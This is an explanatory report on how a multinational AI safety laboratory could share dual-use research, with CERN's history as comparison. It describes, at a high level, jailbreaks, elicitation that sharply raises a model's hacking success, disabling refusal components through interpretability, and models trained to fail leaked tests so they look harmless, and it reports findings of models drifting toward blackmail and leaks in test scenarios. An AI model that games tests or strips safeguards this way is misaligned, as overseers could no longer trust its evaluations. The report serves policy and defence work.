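# Sharing Sensitive AI Safety Research in a Multinational Public Laboratory

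## What would a multinational AI safety laboratory share, and why is sharing difficult?

A joint laboratory is a research organisation that several states fund and govern together. The best known is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which twelve European countries founded in 1954 to study particle physics on a scale none of them could afford alone. For almost a decade, scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed an equivalent for artificial intelligence. Some want it to do AI safety research, which is work on measuring, preventing and correcting dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems. A safety researcher might test whether a model can help an amateur break into a company's network, or develop a way to stop the model from giving such help.

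Supporters expect profit-driven companies to produce too few of the things everyone needs, such as standard tests and auditing tools. A public laboratory could supply them and bring in researchers from countries with little computing power. Around 2024, the London think tank Chatham House wrote that such a laboratory would need data centres, staff to deal with companies and governments, and privileged access to the most advanced models and the data behind them. That access would be difficult to arrange. The laboratory would probably not own the most capable models, so it would have to borrow them from companies, most of them American or Chinese, and then let researchers from many countries study them.

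### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit there in 2017. The phrase now covers projects with little in common. People who use it disagree about whether the institution should train new models, build useful applications or do safety research, and about whether it should be one site, a network of sites or just a common fund.

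Some people use "CERN for AI" to mean pooled computing for new models. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility that takes over the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, likewise argued for merging the leading efforts into one highly secure project. European advocates tend to favor a more regional project. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build its own trustworthy models so that it depends less on foreign firms.

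Others mean a safety research centre that would study models companies have built, which is the version Chatham House examined most closely. Still others mean a distributed network. Science|Business reported in *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) that scientific advisers to the European Commission recommended an institute spread across the continent that would give scientists computing power, data and training. Critics complained that the plan was too narrow and too scattered.

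*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay, treats the ambiguity of the label "CERN for AI" as a reason for suspicion. The author thinks the politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, which would do little for safety. Merging all the companies and pausing development would do a lot, but the author does not expect that to happen. The author objects to a third version, a safety research centre, because the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. In a reply below the essay, drafted with an AI model, the author gives a second-hand count from the Simon Institute, a policy organisation, of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under the label.

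The sharing problem depends on which kind of laboratory is meant. A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would create its own secrets and could set its own rules for them. A safety centre would hold secrets that belong to companies and that governments regard as strategic, so its rules would have to satisfy outsiders as well as its members. A network might move only results between national sites and leave the models where they are.

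### What the laboratory would handle

The most sensitive item is the file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the owner can't control what they do with it.

Researchers can learn a good deal about a model without having a copy of its weights. Black-box access means they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access means they can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, whether or not they can take a copy away. Whether they can take a copy matters a great deal in what follows, because people often treat "seeing the weights" and "having the weights" as the same thing.

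The timing of access also matters. Pre-deployment access lets outside testers test a model before its release, while the developer can still change it.

Black-box access lowers the risk of copying but does not remove it. Someone who can only query a model can still use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model acquires some of its abilities.

The laboratory would also produce its own test results and testing methods. Test results record what a model did, for instance that it completed 12 of 20 hacking exercises. Testing methods are the exercises, software and scoring rules used to produce those results. They also include elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. A model's first attempt may understate what it can do, so testers give it better instructions, extra tools and repeated tries. Good elicitation guards against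 a falsely reassuring score, but the same techniques also help anyone who wants the model to perform better.

Safety techniques are methods for making a model behave as intended or for catching it when it does not. Some change the model through training, and others monitor it from outside. Incident reports are accounts of something that went wrong or nearly did. Airlines have long exchanged reports of near misses so that crews can learn from each other's experience. An AI incident report might describe how a model got out of a test environment and which security flaw it used.

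### Findings that leak capability

Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both a peaceful or protective purpose and a harmful or military one. A locksmith who publishes an account of how a popular lock fails helps the manufacturer fix it but also shows burglars how to open it, and the burglars may benefit more until the manufacturer replaces the lock. The incident report just described is dual-use in the same way.

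Capability leakage is the passing of a model, or of knowledge that helps build or misuse one, to someone not meant to have it. It can happen most obviously through theft, but also through a published paper or a conversation at a conference. Giving a laboratory access to a model creates some of this risk. Chatham House noted that researchers who design tests may need to be able to copy a model, and that copies could undermine the company's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly. It thought the danger was smaller for research on how models function internally, since much of that research may not need the latest models. The risk therefore depends on the research programme. A laboratory could do some useful work on old or openly available models at very little risk, but governments would learn little from it about the newest models.

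### Vetting the people who see them

States that lend or pay for sensitive material want to know who will see it. Vetting means checking a person's background and loyalties before granting access, and a security clearance is the formal result. In a national laboratory, one government vets everyone by its own standard. The members of a joint laboratory have to accept one another's judgement, agree on a common standard or let a single state decide for all, and security services find each of these options difficult to accept.

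Export controls also complicate sharing, because they restrict the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners even when nothing crosses a border. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export. In the United States, for example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a visiting colleague from India may have exported it to India. Such exchanges are routine in a joint laboratory, so much depends on the host state, the country where the laboratory is located. The host state issues the visas, and its export law applies inside the laboratory unless a treaty provides otherwise.

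### Members who leave with what they know

CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, fills a 27-kilometre tunnel that a departing country cannot take with it. That country's physicists keep what they have learned, but they lose the beam they need for their next experiment. Member countries therefore have a reason to stay.

Most of what an AI safety laboratory would produce has no such anchor. A copied file works as well as the original, the owner still has the original, and nobody can prove that a departing member has deleted every copy. Testing methods and safety techniques are even easier to take, since researchers can remember them. A departing state would lose access to future findings and its share of the computing power. Those losses would matter, particularly in a field where methods become outdated quickly, but the state would keep everything it had obtained before it left.

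A laboratory can contain files more easily than knowledge. It can keep model weights on its own computers and let researchers work on them there, with no means of copying them out, much as physicists travel to use a particle accelerator. No comparable arrangement exists for an insight, because researchers still know it when they leave.

The practices that made CERN a success offer little help with sharing sensitive research. Holger Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories and campaign for a CERN for AI, name six features behind CERN's success. One is that scientists come from all over Europe for a while and then take their experience back to their home institutions. This movement is pure gain for particle physics, but in a laboratory that handles dual-use knowledge it is also the most likely channel for leaks, and banning it would remove much of what smaller members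 hope to get for their money. Frazier has broader doubts about the analogy. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, he compares particle physics with AI research, which is already spread over many places, and concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice.

### What exists in December 2026

News searches in early December 2026 found no joint AI safety research laboratory founded or funded by governments. The nearest equivalent was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the Élysée, the French president's office, describes an open, non-profit AI research laboratory with starting resources of more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over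 five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to roughly 11,400 AI chips running continuously.

EFAI is a joint laboratory that is still being set up but already has members, money and computing power. Its legal body, a form of consortium under EU law, still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. But the founders present it chiefly as a way to keep AI talent in Europe and help start new technology companies. They also promise open science, which suits that purpose but would be hard to maintain in a laboratory with many dual-use findings. EFAI also would not meet Hoos and Irgens's standard for a CERN, which requires a founding treaty and only public money.

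Several other European projects use the name "CERN for AI" or are easily confused with it. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) uses "akin to a CERN for AI" to describe a public-private partnership for gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words, and they are right on this point, because a computing centre that rents out capacity has no common research programme and no findings to guard. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, described a €30 billion call with only about €1 billion committed. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) covers RAISE, a scheme that collects pledges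 of model access and computing for scientists and is not a laboratory. CERN itself has signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral, as Constantin (2026) reported in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, but the planned model will learn from simulated particle collisions and has nothing to do with AI safety.

Governments have meanwhile put more effort into common rules than into common research. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China, where most of the leading companies are, did not sign, and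 neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common evaluation standards would be useful to a joint laboratory, but countries can adopt them without creating one.

Governments that invest in laboratories and testing mostly do so at home. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is a national project, worth up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, are also national, though some have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the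 International Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes also work together in pairs. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, the British and Canadian institutes are to share information on frontier risks and capabilities. The two governments have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which a joint laboratory would do every day.

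## Which AI safety findings could also help build or misuse powerful models?

The harm from a leak depends on what leaks and who obtains it. A rival developer wants to build a better model for less money. A rival state wants that too, and may also want to break into foreign networks or steal foreign models. A criminal usually can't train a powerful model and would rather get more harmful help from existing models. Most kinds of safety findings would help at least one of these outsiders, but few would help all of them equally.

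### How each kind of finding could help an outsider

Elicitation methods are the clearest case, because they are designed to improve a model's performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers use this instruction, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some models. A rival company or state could build a new method of this kind into its own models, and a criminal could immediately try it on any model they can access.

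Test sets for dangerous capabilities carry a different risk, because the questions and marking schemes may contain specialist knowledge about weapons or hacking. A state weapons programme could use that knowledge, and could also use the test to measure its progress towards a model with the dangerous ability. A rival developer might train its model to fail exactly the questions in a leaked test, so that the model appears harmless. Researchers can lower the risk by testing similar but harmless tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they often measure how much a model helps with tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. However, nobody knows quite how well the results carry over to dangerous tasks.

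Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may show which part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that publishing such an analysis makes it available to attackers too. A criminal who has downloaded an open model could try to disable that part. Interpretability could also help developers build more powerful models. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), found that the field had historically done little for capability, but it listed some exceptions. Work on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, inspired improvements in model design. The logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation, inspired more efficient ways of running models.

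Training methods that make models more reliable mostly help those who train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. RLHF can make a model both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning side effects on performance. A better method of this kind would most help rival developers and states that support them, and would be of almost no use to a criminal who only rents access to a model.

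Criminals have the most to gain from findings about safeguard flaws. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The release policy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a flaw as more dangerous if the same attack works on many models, can be used at scale, or affects open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so they can't repair the copies that other people hold.

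Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a detailed report of a cyber incident at a leading AI company could spread knowledge of the company's vulnerabilities and make theft of its models more likely. A state intelligence service would probably benefit most, since it has the staff and patience for such a theft. A shared definition of an AI incident carries no such risk, although it belongs to the same field of work.

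### Thurnherr's three tiers

These differences make a single rule for "safety research" useless. Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, offers a way to sort this research in a paper written for the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs). Both countries are home to leading AI companies, so their institutes know more than most other members of the International Network.

The framework applies to information that would do some good if an institute shared it, by building trust, adding to other institutes' capacity or helping them agree about risks. The institute then asks two questions:

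1. Could the information include sensitive or proprietary material, such as a company's trade secrets?
2. If it leaked, could it advance capability research or increase national security risks, including misuse?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the network by default. If either answer is yes, it doesn't share it for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

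Thurnherr uses the term "no brainers" for information that institutes should share by default, including lessons about running an institute, research agendas, standards for evaluating models and managing risks, definitions of AI incidents, and evaluation software such as the British institute's Inspect platform. Institutes can share all of this without revealing a company's secrets or ways to make a model more dangerous.

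Much of a testing laboratory's everyday work would fall in the "gray area". Thurnherr puts preliminary research here because it may contain an unnoticed capability advance. Detailed evaluation methods also belong here, since they may include elicitation techniques. Risk estimates and capability forecasts are included because they could give a malicious actor a reason to seek access to a particular model. The tier also covers the results of tests on released models, including tests done before release if the institute shares the results afterwards.

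An institute should withhold "high trust" information from the network by default. This category consists of detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results shared before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and proprietary information such as weights, training data and algorithmic secrets.

The question about proprietary material is there largely because the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. A company may stop cooperating if it finds its secrets circulating among a dozen governments. Thurnherr notes that this would be less of a concern if the institutes gained the power to compel disclosure. A joint laboratory that borrowed its models from companies would also depend on their goodwill.

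The framework has two weaknesses. Its categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. For example, "detailed evaluation methods" covers tests for both biased hiring advice and hacking. The framework also treats benefit as pass-or-fail, without weighing its size against the size of the risk. If a leak might help a competitor slightly, an institute that followed the framework strictly would withhold a finding that could prevent a disaster.

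### Which areas rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues address a harder case, cooperation between states that distrust each other, and consider four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it might help a rival catch up. It might expose other national secrets, such as the layout of a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI-assisted attacks. It might also give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

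They then rate four areas of work against those risks. Verification means using technical methods to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
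|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure. They don't rank the four areas further, and they stress that states need not avoid evaluations and infrastructure. Their ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and several assume that the partners will avoid the most sensitive topics.

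The result is somewhat awkward for a joint laboratory, because testing frontier models would be central to its work and testing is one of the two harder areas. The four areas don't include interpretability or training methods. But the paper identifies safer work within the harder areas. Rivals could jointly test whether models produce false or biased content, study the theory of evaluation, or build general testing software. They could also evaluate the systems that monitor a model from outside, which Bucknall and colleagues think carries less risk than evaluating the model itself.

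Such selective sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A safety technique is easiest to share when it can be explained without revealing important details of the dangerous system.

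*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, takes a similar view. It describes "areas of mutual interest" in which even competitors gain by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. Its examples include risk thresholds, verification mechanisms and certain risk evaluations. The agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are close to a single school of thought. The Singapore document cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea, and Thurnherr is one of Bucknall's co-authors.

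### Does safety work make models more capable?

The ratings rest on the assumption that people can tell safety research from capability research. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Safetywashing* (2024) by examining whether scores on safety benchmarks, the field's standard tests, simply rise as models become more capable.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that varies most between models. That mix accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared the models' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0%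 that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that people tend to prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
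| Absence of stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP) | −86.0% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues warned that this allowed "safetywashing", in which a developer presents an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. A technique that raises one of the top four scores might do so just by making the model more capable. If so, a laboratory that shared the technique would be helping others build more capable models.

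The correlations can't settle that question, though, because they compare different models and provide little evidence about what a particular technique does to one model. A more capable model will know more about ethics, but some ways of improving a model's ethics may not make it more capable. A negative correlation also doesn't show that findings are safe to share. Hazardous knowledge has the most negative correlation in the table, yet tests of hazardous knowledge are among the riskiest things a laboratory could leak.

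The connection is looser in more recent measurements, at least in tests of how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) examined whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. The correlation between general quality and safety was about 0.10, or 10% in Ren and colleagues' notation, although the two works use different formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the comparison and among the most prone to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also strong but much less prone to it.

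Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary multi-step tasks and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. When the team roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation changed to 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. The samples are small and the team calls its analyses exploratory, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the changes suggest that the measured link between knowledge and safety can depend on which models are tested. It can also depend on the scoring rule. On one benchmark, in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, the link with knowledge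 was strong under one rule and weak under another.

A joint laboratory therefore couldn't decide what to share from labels such as "alignment" or "robustness". Before sharing a training method, it could apply the method to one model and compare the model's scores on general capability tests before and after. A large gain would be a reason to treat the method as capability research, whatever its inventors call it.

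### A worked example

Suppose researchers at a joint laboratory are testing an unreleased model on 50 hacking exercises. The model solves 5 with ordinary instructions. One researcher devises a new elicitation method, and the model solves 30. The developer did not know the model could do this. The laboratory could now share four things: the aggregate score, the method, the exercises, and the transcripts, which record everything the model did.

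The aggregate score is the least revealing. Under Thurnherr's framework, it is still high-trust information until the model's release, because competitors could learn about an unreleased product from it. It might also attract attackers by revealing a hidden ability worth looking for. After release, it moves to the gray area. By then the developer may have strengthened the safeguards, and the case for sharing is good, since defenders can learn of the risk from "30 of 50" without anyone learning how to get that result. The MLCommons policy likewise allows public reports to include aggregate results, scoring methods and broad categories of attack.

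Detailed evaluation methods normally fall in Thurnherr's gray area, but this method belongs in the high-trust tier. It made the model six times as successful at hacking, so a leak would clearly aid misuse. The laboratory should also find out whether the method works on other models. If it works on open-weight models, the developer's repairs will protect only one product, and a criminal could use the method on those models.

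The laboratory would need to sort the tasks one by one. An exercise based on an old flaw that everyone has repaired could go in the gray area. An exercise that uses an unrepaired flaw in real software is high-trust information, because the flaw is dangerous with or without an AI model. The laboratory could share an evaluation standard with the whole network that contains only the general rules, such as which skills to test and what counts as a success.

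The transcripts are the most sensitive item because they contain the other three. They show the instructions that make up the method, the text of each task and every step of the successful attacks. A rival could also use them for distillation, as 30 worked examples of successful hacking. They belong in the high-trust tier even if the model is released. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reflects a similar judgement about what developers should show outside evaluators. At its minimal level of disclosure, a developer only makes statements about its internal tests, while at the most comprehensive level it shares transcripts of attacks on the model.

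### Publish or withhold?

Many researchers would object that this much secrecy is itself harmful, because defenders can't prepare for attacks they haven't heard of, and attackers may already know about them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the answers of AI search engines, gives this reason for publishing its measurements. Manipulators can already buy the know-how from companies that sell such manipulation, while defenders need the figures to decide what to fix first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, legal limits, classification and fear of spreading harmful information have left a gap in the evidence on biological and chemical risks, and experts remain very unsure how large those risks are.

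Keeping safety research secret can also hide its mistakes. Wang and colleagues found a serious flaw in R-Judge, the benchmark on records of agents' actions. A model that answered "unsafe" every time, without reading the records, would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, better than five of the 21 models they tested. They were able to find the flaw because the benchmark's data and scoring code were public. If a laboratory had kept the benchmark private, governments might have relied on its scores for years.

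The usual reply is that defenders and checkers can get most of what they need without the dangerous details. The search-engine study, for example, reports aggregate measurements but withholds the templates that would make manipulation easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* opposes restrictions on interpretability research as a whole, but it also advises researchers to help developers fix a flaw before publishing a detailed analysis of it, and sometimes not to publish at all. The MLCommons policy suggests a useful distinction between publications that merely document a weakness and those that substantially reduce the work needed to exploit it.

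In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) turns this reply into a procedure with four levels of disclosure. Researchers may publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, give sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, or announce the finding now and release the details later. A committee that includes at least one reviewer from outside the study decides on each restriction. It must state who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm is, whether milder measures would suffice, which level applies, and when it will reconsider. Its members sign a public notice that the restriction exists. Anyone may challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision. Navaie designed the procedure for journals, funders and research organisations,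 so a joint laboratory would need a further rule on which member states may see the restricted material.

Navaie also offers some evidence that publishing research openly does not guarantee that anyone checks it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but it suggests that a laboratory that required independent replication of its secret findings could check them better than the open field checks its published ones.

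This reply is convincing for the method and transcripts in the worked example, where a few vetted replicators could confirm the result. It is weaker for test sets and scoring rules, because only people outside the vetted group may notice their faults. All five people who found the fault in R-Judge describe themselves as independent researchers, and a committee of governments seems unlikely to invite them. A laboratory would therefore do better to publish its scoring rules and harmless sample tasks by default, and to reserve vetted access for material that would make an attack easier.

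When to publish also depends on whether a developer can repair the flaw. If so, a delay of a few weeks greatly hinders attackers with little harm to defenders. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the developer cannot repair the copies other people are running, and continued secrecy leaves those people unaware that they need other protection. The laboratory might then have to warn them early, in general terms, even though the warning will also prompt some attackers to look for the flaw.

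## How did CERN keep military research out while publishing everything?

CERN's founders chose a subject in which they expected almost nothing to need protection, so they mostly avoided having to decide whether to publish each finding. They made that choice between 1949 and 1954, when governments treated much of nuclear physics as a military secret.

### Accelerators but no reactor

Europeans were already discussing a joint laboratory before the United States took an interest. In the letters *CERN's Early History Revisited*, Khan (2005) recalled that the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed one in December 1949 to stop physicists from leaving for North America. Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, credited several other physicists and a Swiss writer. None of them could be sure that Washington would tolerate the plan. The historian Krige (2004) explains in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth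 of CERN* that high-energy physics, which studies particles by smashing them together, was not yet a separate field, and most people associated physics with reactors, bombs and state secrets.

In June 1950, the American physicist and Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed at a UNESCO conference in Florence that European governments pool their money for regional research centres, starting with a particle accelerator. He had the State Department's approval. Newspaper readers could easily have mistaken the proposal for something closer to a bomb project, because The New York Times reported it under the headline *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950).

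Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York that nine universities ran together. Brookhaven had a big accelerator under construction and a research reactor about to start, so many Europeans assumed they would get both. Rabi insisted on the accelerator alone. He thought a reactor would ruin the collaboration, because each government would put its own atomic programme and its private dealings with Washington ahead of a shared programme.

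A reactor would also have kept West Germany out, because Allied law barred Germans from applied nuclear physics and reactor construction. In a reply to the 2005 letters, Krige (2005) wrote that the French were promoting a reactor and that Rabi wanted to signal American disapproval. A laboratory with only accelerators could admit German physicists while keeping them on non-military work.

That suited American plans to tie West Germany into Europe, and Washington also expected to benefit from the science. In 1952 Alan Waterman, the director of the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission that some of America's most vital weapons, including radar and the atomic bomb, had grown out of open research abroad. A panel that included Rabi had written in a State Department report of May 1950 that scientific exchanges also let American scientists discreetly judge the abilities of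 their Soviet colleagues. The United States, the leading nuclear power, therefore supported an open laboratory partly because it was best placed to use the results.

### What the Convention requires

CERN's founding treaty, the Convention, dates from 1 July 1953 and came into force on 29 September 1954. Both rules are in one sentence of the original text, which appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960): CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available".

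Other articles of the Convention make these rules hard to get around. The basic programme consists of two accelerators and closely related work, such as theory and the study of cosmic rays. Any supplementary programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, and any amendment to the Convention needs every member's written acceptance, so a majority that wanted military research could not simply vote for it. Staff also may not take instructions from any government.

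The publication rule applies only to what CERN produces. Member states must help exchange people and information, but each may hold back anything it considers damaging to its security. France could therefore pursue nuclear weapons at home while French physicists published everything they did in Geneva.

The military ban prohibits CERN from working for armed forces, but it can't prevent them from reading CERN's papers and using what they find.

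### Why the two rules work together

A defence ministry has little reason to commission research that its rivals will read at the same time, so the publication rule helps to enforce the military ban. The ban also makes it easier to publish everything, because partners don't bring in military secrets that CERN would have to protect. Because CERN has no secrets of its own, it can choose physicists for their competence and worry much less about their loyalties. A departing member also can't take away scientific results that the others lack.

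The physicist John Ellis describes the benefits of keeping military research out of CERN in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, a collection by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025). About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries work on projects at CERN. It has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, Iran and the United States and, until recently, Russia and Ukraine. The collection argues against military research at civilian institutions, so Ellis is hardly neutral, but a weapons laboratory could not host teams from all these countries.

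CERN has since extended the publication rule beyond papers with a 2022 policy that also covers data, software and hardware, according to Science|Business' *CERN publishes first report on its open science policy*. An AI laboratory with the same policy would publish its test questions, code and perhaps the weights of any model it trained.

### Partners with a fence

CERN has less control over the institutes that send it researchers. Non-member countries sign cooperation agreements that let them use the results only for non-military purposes, and the agreements for individual experiments have similar wording. These promises are slightly odd because they bind only those who sign, while CERN publishes the results where any army can read them.

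In practice, Ellis writes, CERN looks at what a possible partner does. He once went with a CERN director-general to visit a research group abroad. The talks went well until the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers, and the meeting soon ended. CERN dropped another institute after discovering that it worked on ballistic missiles. But CERN collaborates with some institutes that do military research, provided that a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones and that only the civilians work with CERN.

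DESY, a large physics centre in Hamburg and one of CERN's most valued partners, may soon test this arrangement. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, while the European Commission and the German government were calling for closer links between civilian and military science. Ellis thinks DESY's partnership with CERN could perhaps survive if DESY fenced off any military research from its other work, though he fears the effect on DESY.

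Physical security does little to control what people know. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether every outside scientist respects its peaceful mission. A rule against military research would be even weaker for AI, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army, and a laboratory that studied the model's safety would be helping both.

### The critics

The physicist André Gsponer left CERN because he came to believe that its work had military uses. He tells the story in *The Physics of high-intensity high-energy Particle Beam Propagation in open Air* (2009). In 1978 he noticed a report with classification stamps that a visiting American physicist had left open on a desk. It concerned particle-beam weapons, which would destroy targets with streams of particles from an accelerator. Gsponer had chosen particle physics because he thought it had no practical uses,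 but in the library he soon found dozens of references to military ones. He later learned that several physicists he admired had advised the American military.

He also reports that Iraqi engineers came to CERN around 1979 and asked about the unusually large magnet in his experiment. He concluded that they wanted the technology to enrich uranium for a bomb. By the end of that year he had left CERN and helped found a peace research institute in Geneva.

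In 1984 Gsponer, the philosopher Jacques Grinevald and two co-authors published a critical book, *La Quadrature du CERN*, which raised the prospect of antimatter weapons. *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, by Gsponer and Hurni, develops that concern. CERN was then the only place in the world that could slow antiprotons down enough to trap them. In 1986 scientists from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, were preparing experiments there, soon after a study for the US Air Force had examined military uses of antimatter. Gsponer and Hurni quote the Convention's ban on military work alongside these facts. The presence of Los Alamos scientists is also hard to reconcile with Ellis's belief that CERN has always applied the ban strictly, unless a civilian group at a weapons laboratory counts as non-military.

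By the critics' own figures, an antimatter weapon was a remote prospect. They estimated that making enough antimatter for one weapon a day would take at least 10 trillion antiprotons a second, and CERN was producing about 10 million. At that rate, a single weapon would have taken a million days, or about 2,700 years. Georges Charpak, a Nobel laureate and Gsponer's first boss at CERN, dismissed the critics who wrote the 1984 book as "illuminati", an insult that did little to answer them. The physicist Matt Strassler gives a better answer when he writes that particle physicists, unlike their predecessors two generations ago, do not currently risk putting new catastrophic power in the hands of autocrats.

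Gsponer's concern about accelerator technology is harder to dismiss, because the magnets and electronics that helped to find a new particle can have immediate uses even though the particle may never have any. CERN (2026) promotes its skills in superconducting magnets, microelectronics and data processing, and names aerospace engineering among the fields that benefit. The United States had little need for CERN's help, since its weapons laboratories built their own accelerators. A country without such laboratories had more to gain, which makes the Iraqi visit the most worrying part of Gsponer's account, although his explanation of the visit is an inference.

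As the report on the desk suggests, an open laboratory is also badly prepared when a visitor brings in a secret, because it holds none of its own. An AI laboratory would often have this problem, because many of the best researchers would come from companies and know things their employers want to protect.

Military uses were once the main complaint about CERN, but *Où va la spirale des hautes énergies du CERN?* (Grinevald and de Rougemont, 2025) opposes its next collider mostly because of the collider's size, electricity use and the land it would take.

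### Is any AI safety research so remote from use?

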